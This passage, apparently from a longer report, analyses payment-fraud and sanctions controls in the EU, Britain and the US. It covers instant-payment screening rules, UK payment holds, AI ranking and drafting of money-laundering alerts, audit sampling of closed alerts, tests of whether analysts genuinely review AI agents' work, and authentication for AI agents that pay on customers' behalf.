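The EU responded by banning both banks from checking the payer or the payee against its asset-freeze lists during an instant transfer. Instead, each bank must check all its own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. Since every payer and payee is some bank's customer, this covers both ends of the payment as long as every bank does these checks. Member states must set the maximum fine for banks that don't at no less than 10% of annual turnover.

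A bank can judge its own customers much better than a name in a payment message, because it has seen their documents. It also needs to clear each customer's false match only once unless the list or the customer's details change. Suppose a bank has a million customers who each make 50 instant payments a year, and 0.5% of the customers have a name similar to one on the list. If the bank screens every payment and doesn't remember earlier results, these customers set off 250,000 alerts a year, which take 12,500 hours to review at three minutes each. If it screens customers instead, it has 5,000 alerts to review, which take 250 hours, plus any that new listings add.

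Nobody has to do that work within seven seconds. The relevant fact is available well before anyone acts on it, as it was with the school building in Minab.

After a new sanctions listing, a customer who really is under sanctions may still empty the account while the bank waits for a person to confirm the match. But if the bank freezes the account automatically, it may lock out someone who only shares the name. The regulation requires banks to check immediately but doesn't say how they should deal with an uncertain match.

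The ban on screening payments is also narrower than it sounds. Banks may still examine an instant payment to comply with:

- EU sanctions other than asset freezes and bans on providing money, such as restrictions on trade
- sanctions that other governments impose, including those of the United States
- laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.

Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* describes the change as applying to certain payments within the EU. A bank that must still compare each payment with an American list will get many of the same false matches and have the same ten seconds to deal with them. GBIC (2023), the German banks' joint committee, anticipated this problem and asked legislators to consider how the new rule would interact with others.

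Banks must report every year what share of payments they rejected because of asset freezes. The first reports were due in April 2025 and cover October 2022 to the end of 2024, so they mostly describe the old system. The Commission has until October 2028 to evaluate the new one. Rejections should fall almost automatically, since banks are no longer allowed to run the check that caused them. It will be harder to find out whether more money now reaches people under sanctions, because the reports count only the payments that banks stopped.

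### Checking the payee's name

Since October 2025, the regulation has also required the bank to check with the payee's bank whether the name and account number match before a customer in the euro area can authorise a transfer. If they almost match, the customer sees the account holder's actual name. If they don't match, the bank warns the customer that the money may go to someone else.

This check uses none of the ten seconds, which start only after the customer has placed the order. It also leaves the decision to the customer, who knows best whom the money is meant for and can take an hour to think about it.

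The bank is not allowed to stop the customer from going ahead, so the warning is a soft block, like the ones the Citigroup trader dismissed. People are more likely to read one warning about one payment than 711 at once, but a scammer can tell the victim in advance to ignore it. A customer who goes ahead bears more of the risk, because a bank that carried out the check properly is not liable if the money goes to the wrong account. The bank must refund the payment if it went astray because the bank failed to carry out the check.

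GBIC told legislators that name matching "will do little to prevent fraud" and that criminals could abuse it. But Oliver Hanmer, who developed Britain's reimbursement system and now works for the consultancy Capgemini, says the similar British check "makes a massive difference", according to American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*.

They may have been thinking of different scams. If a thief changes the account number on a timber merchant's invoice, the name no longer matches the account and the building firm gets a warning. In a romance scam, the victim usually types in the name the scammer supplied, which can be the account holder's real name. The check then shows a match, which may reassure the victim. Hanmer himself says the check mainly hinders less sophisticated fraudsters, though a real name on an account also gives investigators a lead.

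Customers can also ask their bank to limit instant payments, either per day or per payment. This applies least privilege to the customer's own account and, unlike the name check, blocks payments over the limit. But customers can change the limit at any time before placing an order, so a scammer who can talk someone into a payment can probably talk them into raising the limit first.

### Up to four days in Britain

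In *authorised push payment fraud*, a criminal tricks a bank customer into sending them money. Because the customer approves the payment, verifying their identity doesn't prevent the fraud. Britain recorded more than 230,000 cases in 2023, with losses of £459.7 million, or about £2,000 per case. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), 98% of this fraud went through Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment system.

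British law gave banks until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment and had never required them to do it in seconds. Banks could also refuse a payment, normally with an explanation, according to a policy note republished by Addleshaw Goddard. The government thought a day was too short to deal with a complicated scam, in which the victim may have spent months getting to know the scammer and may not believe the bank.

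HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gave banks three more business days from 30 October 2024. For a payment ordered on a Monday, it works like this:

| Deadline | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| End of Tuesday | Establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer |
| End of Tuesday | Tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what the bank needs to know, unless telling them would be unlawful |
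| End of Friday | Finish its enquiries and either send the payment or refuse it |

If the customer orders the payment on a Thursday, the last deadline falls on the following Wednesday. The bank may use the extra time only to contact the customer or someone else who can help it decide, and only for as long as it needs to. It can't hold a whole category of payments, such as everything sent to cryptocurrency exchanges, without grounds for suspicion. The rule covers sterling transfers within the United Kingdom, but not card payments or other payments that the payee starts.

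The Treasury hopes that the pause will "break the spell" of the fraudster. A victim being rushed by a scammer on the telephone may reconsider after two days and a conversation with a relative. The EU's instant-payment rules contain no comparable pause, so a bank there has to resolve any doubts about a payment before the customer places the order or in the ten seconds afterwards.

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse many victims of these scams. Shortly before then, the Payment Systems Regulator reduced the maximum reimbursement to £85,000, Hogan Lovells reports. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, and a bank can make the victim bear up to the first £100 of the loss.

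Unlike the officials who approve military software, a British bank must pay for some of the delay it causes. If it holds a payment, it must cover any interest and charges the customer incurs as a result, whether or not it eventually sends the money.

### What the government counted

The government estimated that the power to hold payments would bring a net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. Banks and other payment firms would receive £96.6 million of that £115.5 million, mainly because they would reimburse fewer victims.

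The range comes from uncertainty about how many payments will look suspicious. The trade body UK Finance estimated that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments would raise a fraud alert, and the government chose 0.12%, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The committee examines the government's impact assessments.

The estimated benefit rises in proportion to that share, so three times as many alerts bring three times the benefit. But more alerts should also delay more genuine payments, and the estimate doesn't include the cost of those delays. It also leaves out almost everything banks would spend on using the power. The government argued that banks would hold payments only when the banks gained from it, which addresses their own costs but not their customers'.

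The chosen 0.12% amounts to about 8 million payments. If that is a yearly number, the benefit is roughly £1.40 per alert, which would pay for less than three minutes of a reviewer's time at £30 an hour. Banks would have to clear most alerts automatically and hold only a small share of these payments.

The government cut its estimate of the yearly benefit to business from £33.1 million to £9.3 million after correcting a spreadsheet error that had inflated the number of alerts and making some smaller changes. The committee accepted the revised estimate but rated the plan for monitoring the results as weak. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the rule, planned to ask banks for voluntary data on how many payments they delayed, how long the delays lasted, what happened to the payments and how much fraud the delays prevented.

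The industry body UK Finance had "long called for" this power, according to EMM Legal. Some firms worried about how much they would owe after a mistaken hold. They asked whether a customer could claim for a profit missed because an investment went through late, and the government answered that the rule covers only interest and charges.

That answer protects the banks but not all of their customers. A buyer whose deposit arrives three days late could lose the house and get back only a little interest. If a bank delays a transfer that a small employer needs to pay wages, it owes the employer any resulting charges, but probably not the staff's overdraft fees. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them, but consumers, charities and the smallest firms can't.

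### Using AI to slow payments down

*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) argues for using AI to find payments it can't classify with confidence and slow them down, so that a person has time to check them. Most banks and software companies instead promote AI as a way to decide faster. The paper comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia but does not represent the bank's official views.

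Their reason is that fraud has become faster. They write that a criminal who wanted a company to wire money used to spend two or three days emailing its staff, but some now use cloned voices and faces to get the transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact.

In the researchers' scheme, software checks how quickly payments are going out, who the payee is and how the amount compares with earlier payments. Routine payments go straight through. For the others, an employee calls the person who requested the payment, using a number already on file, and records the result before releasing the money. They expect the call to add about three minutes, although fully verifying a large payment could take 15 to 20. They suggest requiring a call for every payment above $500,000, plus a second person's approval if the payee's details on such a payment change.

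Calling back on a number already on file matters more than taking extra time to decide. In 2021, criminals used an AI-generated voice to persuade a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates to approve a $35 million transfer. The manager had spoken to the real executive before and noticed nothing wrong. Another half hour on the same call would probably not have helped him, because the criminals controlled everything he could hear. Calling the number on file would have let him check with the real executive.

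Jagtiani and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software. A bank may feel safe when several models all approve a payment, but models trained on the same past frauds will tend to miss the same new one. The researchers cite the American property company Zillow, whose pricing models all relied on the assumption that house prices would keep rising. Zillow bought too many homes at too high a price and lost $881 million in 2021. The researchers recommend using models that differ, and involving a person when the models disagree. This can't catch a fraud that every model misses, but it gives the reviewer a shorter and more useful list of payments to check.

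The paper offers little evidence that the approach works. Its main example is an invented bank with 800 alerts a day, 90% of them false. At 15 minutes each, the alerts take 200 hours of work. An AI assistant that halves the number of alerts and cuts the time for each to nine minutes would reduce this to 60 hours. But the paper bases the halving on a software company's page about security logs, not payment alerts. It also forecasts a 10–15% rise in the cost of fighting fraud in the first six to twelve months.

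In Britain, UK Finance recorded losses from authorised push payment fraud of just over £450 million in 2024. That was 2% less than in 2023, but the number of cases fell by 20%, so the average loss per case rose by about 22%. One possible explanation is that banks got better at stopping small scams than large ones. The new British rules applied only from October 2024, so these figures provide almost no evidence of their effect.

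Customers may mind delays less than banks fear. Javelin Strategy & Research surveyed 5,000 consumers in October 2025, according to American Banker. A fifth had had a card payment declined over suspected fraud in the previous year, and 70% of that group thought such declines were necessary. Javelin's analyst concluded that people accept more friction than banks realise.

The survey result is encouraging, but a declined card is a small nuisance for anyone who carries another one. A four-day hold on a rent payment is much worse, and the survey didn't cover that. It also measured opinions rather than behavior, and some people who approve of declines in principle may still change banks after the second one.

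### When a hold pays for itself

Suppose *s* is the share of held payments that are scams, and *H* is the average cost of delaying a genuine payment. As before, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss from each scam and *w* is the cost of labour. A hold breaks even when

*s* × *d* × *L* = *w* + (1 − *s*) × *H*

which gives

*s* = (*w* + *H*) / (*d* × *L* + *H*)

The average British scam in 2023 cost about £2,000. The other numbers here are invented. Staff spend half an hour on each held payment at £30 an hour (*w* = £15), the delay costs a genuine customer £25, and the hold stops half of the scams (*d* = 0.5):

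*s* = (15 + 25) / (1,000 + 25) = 3.9%

The hold is therefore worthwhile if at least one held payment in 26 is a scam. If 10% are scams, as among the alerts at Jagtiani and colleagues' invented bank, each hold prevents £100 of loss and costs £37.50. If 0.2% are scams, which was the share of real matches among sanctions alerts in the worst case banks reported, each hold prevents £2 of loss and costs almost £40.

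The result depends heavily on how long the delay lasts and what it holds up:

| Check | Labour | Cost of delay to a genuine customer | Catch rate | Scam share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute call, £2,000 payment | £1.50 | £0.50 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Hold of several days, £2,000 payment | £15 | £25 | 50% | 3.9% |
| Hold of several days, £50,000 house deposit | £15 | £2,000 | 50% | 7.5% |

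Even if the call catches only half as many scams as the long hold, it is justified at about a tenth of the scam share needed to justify the hold. A bank should therefore call about many payments and use the long hold only for the few it still doubts after the call. Holding the house deposit requires stronger suspicion than holding a smaller payment, even though far more money is at stake, because the delay would cause some buyers to lose the house.

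If that £50,000 deposit goes to a scammer, the sending bank has to reimburse about £24,950, half of the loss after the £100 excess. If the bank holds a genuine payment, it owes only interest and charges, say £50. With the same labour cost and catch rate, holding such payments becomes worthwhile for the bank when 0.5% of them are scams, compared with 7.5% when the buyer's losses count too. A bank that followed only its own interest would therefore hold up 199 genuine buyers to examine one scam. The legal requirement for reasonable grounds protects those buyers, but only if the regulator checks how banks apply it.

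## AI review of money-laundering alerts

Suspected money laundering is less urgent than a suspected scam, where a bank has seconds, or at most a few days, to stop the payment. In laundering cases, the money has usually moved by the time anyone looks, and an American bank has 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it.

The pressure to automate comes from volume, as it did with the target lists in Gaza. Nineteen American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017, according to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group. The great majority led to no report. Banks therefore want software to rank alerts, write up cases, or close the least suspicious alerts without human review.

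### One alert from start to finish

FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, divides the work into six stages in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), but leaves banks free to organise it differently. The invented alert below concerns *structuring*, in which someone splits up cash to avoid the report that banks must file on any cash transaction above $10,000.

1. **Monitoring.** A rule flags any account with three cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in ten days. A café pays in $9,400, $9,700 and $9,600 within a week.
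2. **First review.** An analyst looks at the account's history. If the café had banked similar takings for years, she would close the alert. But the account is two months old and each deposit left by wire the next morning, so she passes it on.
3. **Building the case.** A second analyst collects the account-opening documents, looks for linked accounts and may ask the owner where the cash comes from.
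4. **Case review.** A senior employee or a committee decides whether the bank must report the café.
5. **Recording a decision not to report.** If the answer is no, someone writes down why.
6. **Reporting.** If the answer is yes, someone writes a narrative, selects the evidence and files a *suspicious activity report*. If the activity continues, the bank reports again every 90 days.

According to the accounting firm PwC (2019), once an analyst decides at the first review that an alert isn't suspicious, nobody investigates it further, apart from some quality checks. Wrongly dismissing an alert at this stage is therefore the hardest mistake to notice. EY (2018), another accounting firm, surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East, India and Africa and found that 67% of investigators worked on first reviews and 4% on quality checks.

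### How many alerts lead nowhere

The 19 American banks filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017, or one for every 25 alerts. The true share of alerts that led to a report could be higher than 4%, because one report can cover several alerts, or lower, because the banks included fraud cases in their count of reports but not in their count of alerts.

EY's figures differ widely by type of business:

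| | Retail | Corporate | Wealth management | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed at first review | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Raised by a data error | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Investigated, but not reported | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Reported | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |

Software companies often claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017) attributes the claim to a PwC report but gives no sample or method. The article appeared on the website of DataVisor, which sells software for reducing false positives.

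An older survey partly supports the figure of at least 90% false positives. ACAMS and EY's *Global AML Insight Series* (2010) asked compliance officers at more than 50 large institutions what share of their alerts was worth investigating. The average answer was 24%, which would make 76% of alerts false positives. But more than half of the respondents said 10% or less, so "at least 90%" fairly described the typical bank. These answers were estimates, and an alert could be worth investigating without leading to a report.

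The range of 90 to 95% is therefore plausible for many banks but too precise for the industry. Calling every unreported alert false is also misleading. For most closed alerts, nobody finds out whether the customer was laundering money, and a report doesn't prove that a customer was. Banks that record police inquiries told the Bank Policy Institute that a median of 4% of their reports led to an inquiry.

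That 4% understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. American institutions filed 4.7 million reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal. Over two years, more than 87% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing, though those filings include routine reports of large cash transactions.

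The lack of feedback is also a problem for AI. A model trained on past alerts learns which customers analysts reported, not necessarily which ones were criminals.

### Staffing one bank

Dividing the American survey's totals by 19 gives an average bank with 842,000 alerts and 33,700 reports a year. The number of analysts it needs depends mostly on how long the first review of an alert takes, which FinCEN says it lacks the data to estimate. The table assumes that an analyst spends 1,500 hours a year on reviews.

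| Minutes per alert | Hours a year | Analysts needed for first review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70,000 | 47 |
| 20 | 281,000 | 187 |
| 47 | 660,000 | 440 |

The 5 and the 20 are invented. The 47 is derived from a dispute between FinCEN and the banks over how long a report takes. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, but a Bank Policy Institute survey found 21.41, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* reports the criticism that FinCEN's estimate leaves out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. If that work explained the whole 19.43-hour difference, and there were 25 alerts for every report, the work would take about 47 minutes per alert.

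The banks want less paperwork, so they have a reason to overstate the time each report takes. But 21.41 hours per report is believable, because 33,700 reports at that rate would occupy 481 people, and the average bank in the 2017 survey had about 740 people in money-laundering compliance.

The later decision on whether to report takes far fewer people. FinCEN assumes that 42% of cases become reports and that each decision takes 20 minutes. On those assumptions, the average bank would have 80,000 cases a year, enough work for 18 people. Most of the savings from automation are therefore in the first review, where the bank closes most of its alerts.

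No single alert has to be reviewed within minutes, but even a small shortage of analysts creates a growing backlog. If a bank's analysts can review only 95% of the alerts that arrive, then after about 19 months a new alert will wait a month for review. The bank can then hire more analysts, loosen its rules so that they raise fewer alerts, or automate some reviews.

### Ranking, drafting and closing

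A ranking model puts the most suspicious alerts at the top of the queue, and analysts still make the decisions. HSBC's work with Google is the best-known early example. Their model scores each customer's overall behaviour, while older systems compare transactions with fixed rules. When Google launched the product in 2023, it said that HSBC had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with over 60% fewer alerts.

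This is a company claim, and "confirmed" presumably means that HSBC's own analysts agreed with the model. If 5% of the old alerts were worth reporting, the claim implies that 25–50% of the new ones were. That would be a large improvement, but the figure doesn't count suspicious customers whom the old rules flagged and the new model missed.

AI agents can also draft the case. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* describes agents that collect the account history, check it against other records, summarise the findings and recommend what to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Singaporean bank DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Those agents work on lending rather than money laundering, but they too prepare a file for an employee to judge.

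Hsu and colleagues sketch an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts. It may read case data, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, file a report, freeze an account or contact anyone. These limits apply least privilege and keep a human in the loop. The example covers only structuring and money that moves rapidly through retail accounts, and excludes terrorist financing and complex shell companies.

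Faster drafting may increase the number of reports without making them more useful. An expert told Thomson Reuters that AI agents would guarantee more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer". Banks already have a reason to file when in doubt. Greg Baer, speaking for large banks, complained to the US Senate in 2018 that examiners judged them by numbers such as how many alerts they generated and how many reports they filed (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). If an agent halved the time per report, a bank could end up filing twice as many reports with the same amount of work, and the police would have twice as much to read.

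Closing alerts with no person involved is the furthest step away from human approval, and it's hard to name a bank that openly does this for money laundering. But most respondents to the 2010 survey already used a simple version, filtering out known false positives before anyone reviewed them. By 2018, more than two-thirds of EY's respondents were investing or planning to invest in software that scores or automatically closes alerts, but EY didn't ask about scoring and closing separately.

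A model that only ranks alerts can also, in effect, close them. If analysts never reach the bottom 40% of the queue, those alerts go unreviewed, and nobody records a reason for closing them.

### What supervisors accept

Supervisors have said more about how banks should control AI than about whether it may close an alert.

In April 2026, the US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, their guidance on managing the risks of models, and referred banks to their broader risk-management practices instead. Hsu, a former head of one of those agencies, and his colleagues write that this gives banks more flexibility but leaves a gap in supervisors' expectations. A bank must still report suspicious activity, whoever or whatever reviewed the alert, and the exclusion does not give it permission to close alerts automatically.

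In July 2026, Singapore's central bank and industry partners published a more specific framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Before an agent acts, software checks its identity and delegated authority, and checks the action against the bank's own controls and risk thresholds. The software also keeps a log that reveals tampering. A bank could use this to stop an agent from closing any alert above a certain score. Even when the agent is allowed to close an alert, the checks don't establish that closing it is right.

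In Britain, the FCA has said it will rely on its existing rules for AI, as it does for trading.

In the best-known court case, the Dutch central bank, DNB, wanted the online bank bunq to ask customers more about the purpose and use of their accounts. bunq argued that this relied on the honesty of fraudsters and that machine learning worked better. On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that DNB had not proved bunq's screening method unlawful, according to Silicon Canals. The tribunal also rejected DNB's objection that bunq gave all its retail customers the same risk profile and so could not recognise unusual transactions, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring*.

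bunq's founder said the court had "paved the way for progress", but the ruling was narrower than that. The court found that DNB had failed to prove part of its case, and it did not decide whether software may close an alert alone. As DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) points out, it also found that bunq had broken rules on checking where customers' money came from, who ultimately owned business customers, and how to vet politically exposed people, such as senior officials.

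In May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for serious deficiencies in how it monitored customers, after examining files that bunq had marked as high-risk (DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025)). The fine shows that a bank can lawfully choose its own method and still be penalized for poor follow-up. It doesn't show that bunq became careless after winning the judgment, because the deficiencies dated from January 2021 to May 2022, before the ruling.

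### Finding wrongly closed alerts

Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, because the customer either doesn't know about it or is glad it was closed. So the bank has to look for its own mistakes, usually by having experienced analysts review a random sample of closed alerts.

Suppose they check 3,000 alerts that software closed and find that it was right every time. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

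(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 0.1%

The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 closures was wrong. If the software closes 500,000 alerts a year, up to about 500 of those closures could still be mistakes.

Some mistakes also matter far more than others. Suppose ten of the 500,000 alerts involve a trafficking network or a terrorist group, and the software wrongly closes all ten. A sample of 3,000 covers 0.6% of the closures, so it has about a 6% chance of including any of the ten. If the software made no other mistakes, it would pass the test about 94% of the time despite missing every serious case.

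To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, the bank would have to check a much larger sample of about 129,000 closures. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 29 people, about a quarter of the 111 that automatic closure would have saved.

Sampling the riskiest closures more heavily is more efficient. Suppose eight of the ten serious cases are among 10,000 closures that involve new companies, cash businesses or transfers to high-risk countries. If the bank takes 2,000 of its 3,000 samples from that group, it has an 83% chance of including at least one serious case. But the bank has to guess correctly where such cases are, and it shouldn't rely on the model's own risk score to do so, because the software closed the alerts on the basis of a low score.

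Even if a sample includes a serious case, the reviewer may miss it. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrong closures, finding none in a sample of 3,000 supports an error rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. Reviewers who see the same records as the software, and know that it closed the alert, may do worse because of automation bias. It would help to hide the software's decision and mix in alerts that other analysts had passed on as suspicious.

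A sample also becomes outdated. Hsu and colleagues propose that the assurance for their alert agent expire after a month, or as soon as the model, its tools or its limits change materially. Checking a new sample of 3,000 every month would take eight people, which the average bank could afford.

Sampling closed alerts can't find customers who never set off an alert. To look for these customers, banks use *below-the-line testing*, in which analysts examine activity just under a rule's threshold, such as three deposits of $8,900. In EY's survey, 74% of respondents tested on both sides of their thresholds.

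Banks should sample their analysts' closures in the same way. Analysts who have to review an alert every few minutes also close some wrongly, and unless the bank measures how often, it can't tell whether the software makes more mistakes.

### Testing whether a sign-off is real

A bank that requires an analyst to approve the AI's reviews can show that she signed every case, but not that she thought about any of them.

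Hsu and colleagues propose classifying an agent by how it is used in practice. On their five-step scale, an agent whose user approves every material action is at T2. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the approval log shows that analysts approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if its settings require approval. The bank would then have to justify it as an agent that works largely alone.

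Several measurements help, though most have an innocent explanation:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | She signs a one-page narrative in 15 seconds | She read the file before opening the approval screen |
| Edit rate | She hasn't changed a word in a month | The agent writes well |
| Rejection rate | She has approved 2,000 cases in a row | The agent was right 2,000 times |
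| Planted errors | She approves half of the cases that the bank has deliberately made wrong | The planted errors were harder to spot than real ones |

A very short approval time can show that an analyst did not properly review a report. FinCEN found that 44% of the reports filed in 2019 had narratives of up to 2,000 characters, about half a page, and another 39% had up to a page. Half a page takes more than a minute to read, so an analyst who approves it in 15 seconds has not read it on that screen. A long approval time is weak evidence of a proper review, because the analyst may have left the case open while doing something else or waited for a minimum time set by the bank to pass.

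Edit and rejection rates, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, depend on both the agent's accuracy and the analyst's attention. They are more useful when they differ between analysts. If one analyst rejects 6% of randomly assigned cases and another rejects none, at least one of them is misjudging how good the agent is.

The bank can tell the two apart by planting errors, because it knows the right answer in those cases. It occasionally inserts a recommendation that is materially wrong, measures the share that analysts stop, and blocks any they approve before it takes effect. For example, it might insert a recommendation to close the café's alert because the deposits "match three years of takings", when the account is two months old.

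The bank needs a fair number of planted errors to measure how often analysts catch them. If analysts catch 9 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If they catch 45 of 50, it narrows to 78–97%. The errors also have to be rare, or they will keep the analysts unusually alert. With one planted error in every 200 cases, an analyst who signs 40 cases a day would see one a week. A team of 20 would provide 50 results in less than three weeks, enough to judge the team, but judging each analyst as precisely would take nearly a year.

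Some planted cases should omit an important fact, such as a linked account, that the analyst could find by opening the original records. A wrong name is easy to spot, but the agent drafting the case also chooses which facts to include, and the analyst can't tell from the draft what it left out. If she catches the wrong names but misses the omissions, she is checking the draft without investigating the customer.

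Hsu and colleagues admit that nobody has established which scores should count as evidence of a genuine review, or whether performance on planted errors predicts how analysts handle unusual real cases. Their paper is a working draft for comment and includes no trial in a bank. They also want protections for employees, because a bank could use the tests to punish them. An analyst who expects punishment for every miss may reject sound cases to be safe, which would raise the false positives that the bank bought the agent to reduce.

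## AI agents that pay on a customer's behalf

Unlike a bank analyst, who signs off cases as part of her job, a customer approves online payments in her own time and may give up on a purchase if approval takes too long. European law therefore lets payment companies skip the customer's approval when their fraud rate is low enough. AI agents that shop for people make the choice of when to require approval more pressing, because an agent that has to ask before every payment saves its owner little effort.

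### When a European payment company may skip the check

*Strong customer authentication* means proving who you are in at least two of three ways: something you know, such as a password, something you have, such as your phone, or something you are, such as your fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and that payee. EU law requires this check for most online payments, with several exemptions. One of them rests on a risk score, and a payment company can use it if three conditions hold:

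- The company's fraud rate is at or below a set level.
- The payment is no larger than the limit for that level.
- The company's software examines the payment in real time and finds nothing suspicious, such as unusual spending, malware or an odd location.

The levels come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018):

| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for bank transfers |
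|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A company calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote payments of that type, according to Better Regulation's copy of the rules. The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirms that the calculation includes payments that customers authenticated (EBA guidance on the exemption). Low fraud on some payments can therefore offset higher fraud on others. Suppose fraud is 0.05% on the card payments a company authenticates and 0.09% on those it exempts. The company can exempt a quarter of its payments by value before its overall rate reaches 0.06%.

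Only the company that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, according to a separate EBA answer. A shop's payment company can therefore skip the check even if the customer's bank has a high fraud rate, although the bank can still insist on the check.

A company that skips the check is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it has a reason to weigh the cost of fraud against the cost of delay. The Pentagon's authorising officials mostly lack that incentive.

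### Fraud with and without the check

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, has the best figures on customer authentication. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had twice the fraud rate when the customer did not authenticate them. That doesn't prove authentication halves fraud, because companies don't skip it at random. Among bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher for authenticated payments, probably because companies skip authentication mainly for safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

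The EBA (2025) also notes that card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the area, where the law doesn't require the check. The countries and their payment companies differ in many other ways, so the check can't explain the whole gap.

Authentication does little to stop scams in which customers approve the payment themselves. These scams accounted for 74% of the money lost to fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier.

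The report also breaks down remote card payments that skipped the check. The reasons matter for AI agents, because several of them are already forms of advance authorisation:

| Why the customer did not authenticate the payment | Fraud rate, first half of 2024 | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk score | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Small amount | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.03% | 0.02% |
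| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Payment started by the shop under an earlier agreement | 0.15% | 0.12% |

Payments that software scored as low-risk had roughly the same fraud rate as remote card payments overall, which was 0.091%. This is a poor result because the software is supposed to pick out safer payments, though fraudsters may deliberately make their payments look low-risk.

The trusted list looks best, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict an agent to certain shops, but its fraud rate was 0.19% as recently as the second half of 2022. For bank transfers, payments to trusted payees had more fraud than average. Small payments didn't have a low fraud rate either. Limiting the amount reduces the loss from each fraud but doesn't by itself make fraud rarer.

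The EBA and ECB count fraud but not the purchases that customers abandon at the authentication step. Payment companies publish abandonment rates, but many of them sell ways to avoid the step and so have a reason to report high rates. We can still calculate how much abandonment would make the check do more harm than good.

For a €100 purchase with a low risk score, the expected fraud at the 2024 rate is between 8 and 9 cents. If authentication halved it, the saving would be about 4 cents. A shop with a 10% profit margin loses €10 when a customer gives up, so the check costs more than it saves if it drives away more than one customer in 250. This helps explain why shops dislike the check. However, the calculation overstates the cost of authentication, because a customer who gives up may come back later or buy the same thing elsewhere.

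### What the new regulation changes

The EU is replacing these payment laws, but the fraud thresholds still apply. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has scheduled its vote on the new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December 2026. If the EU publishes the law in early 2027, the main refund rules will take effect between November 2028 and January 2029.

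The agreed text keeps the risk-score exemption and clarifies how it applies, according to the lawyers Zammit and Savona. The EBA must still submit detailed standards, including those on exemptions, within a year of the law entering into force, according to Vixio's *Revised EU Payments Regulation Package Moves Closer With Release of Draft Texts*. The thresholds could change then.

### How a bank can recognise an agent

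All of these rules assume that a person is paying. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, says he recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubts his own bank would notice that anyone but him was using his account. An agent with the customer's phone, internet address and login looks just like the customer to the bank.

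Meena Athinathan of the consultancy Cognizant says in the same article that a bank needs to confirm that it is dealing with the right person, that the right agent is acting for that person, that the agent has permission, and that the customer intended what the agent did.

The card networks mostly address the first three. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, build on *tokens*, the substitute card numbers that phones already use for contactless payments. The customer adds her card to an agent and proves her identity once. The network then issues a token for that agent, so a thief could do little with the token elsewhere. She can cancel it without replacing the card. Mastercard also registers agents before they can pay, and Visa lets customers set spending conditions that it can check when the agent asks to pay.

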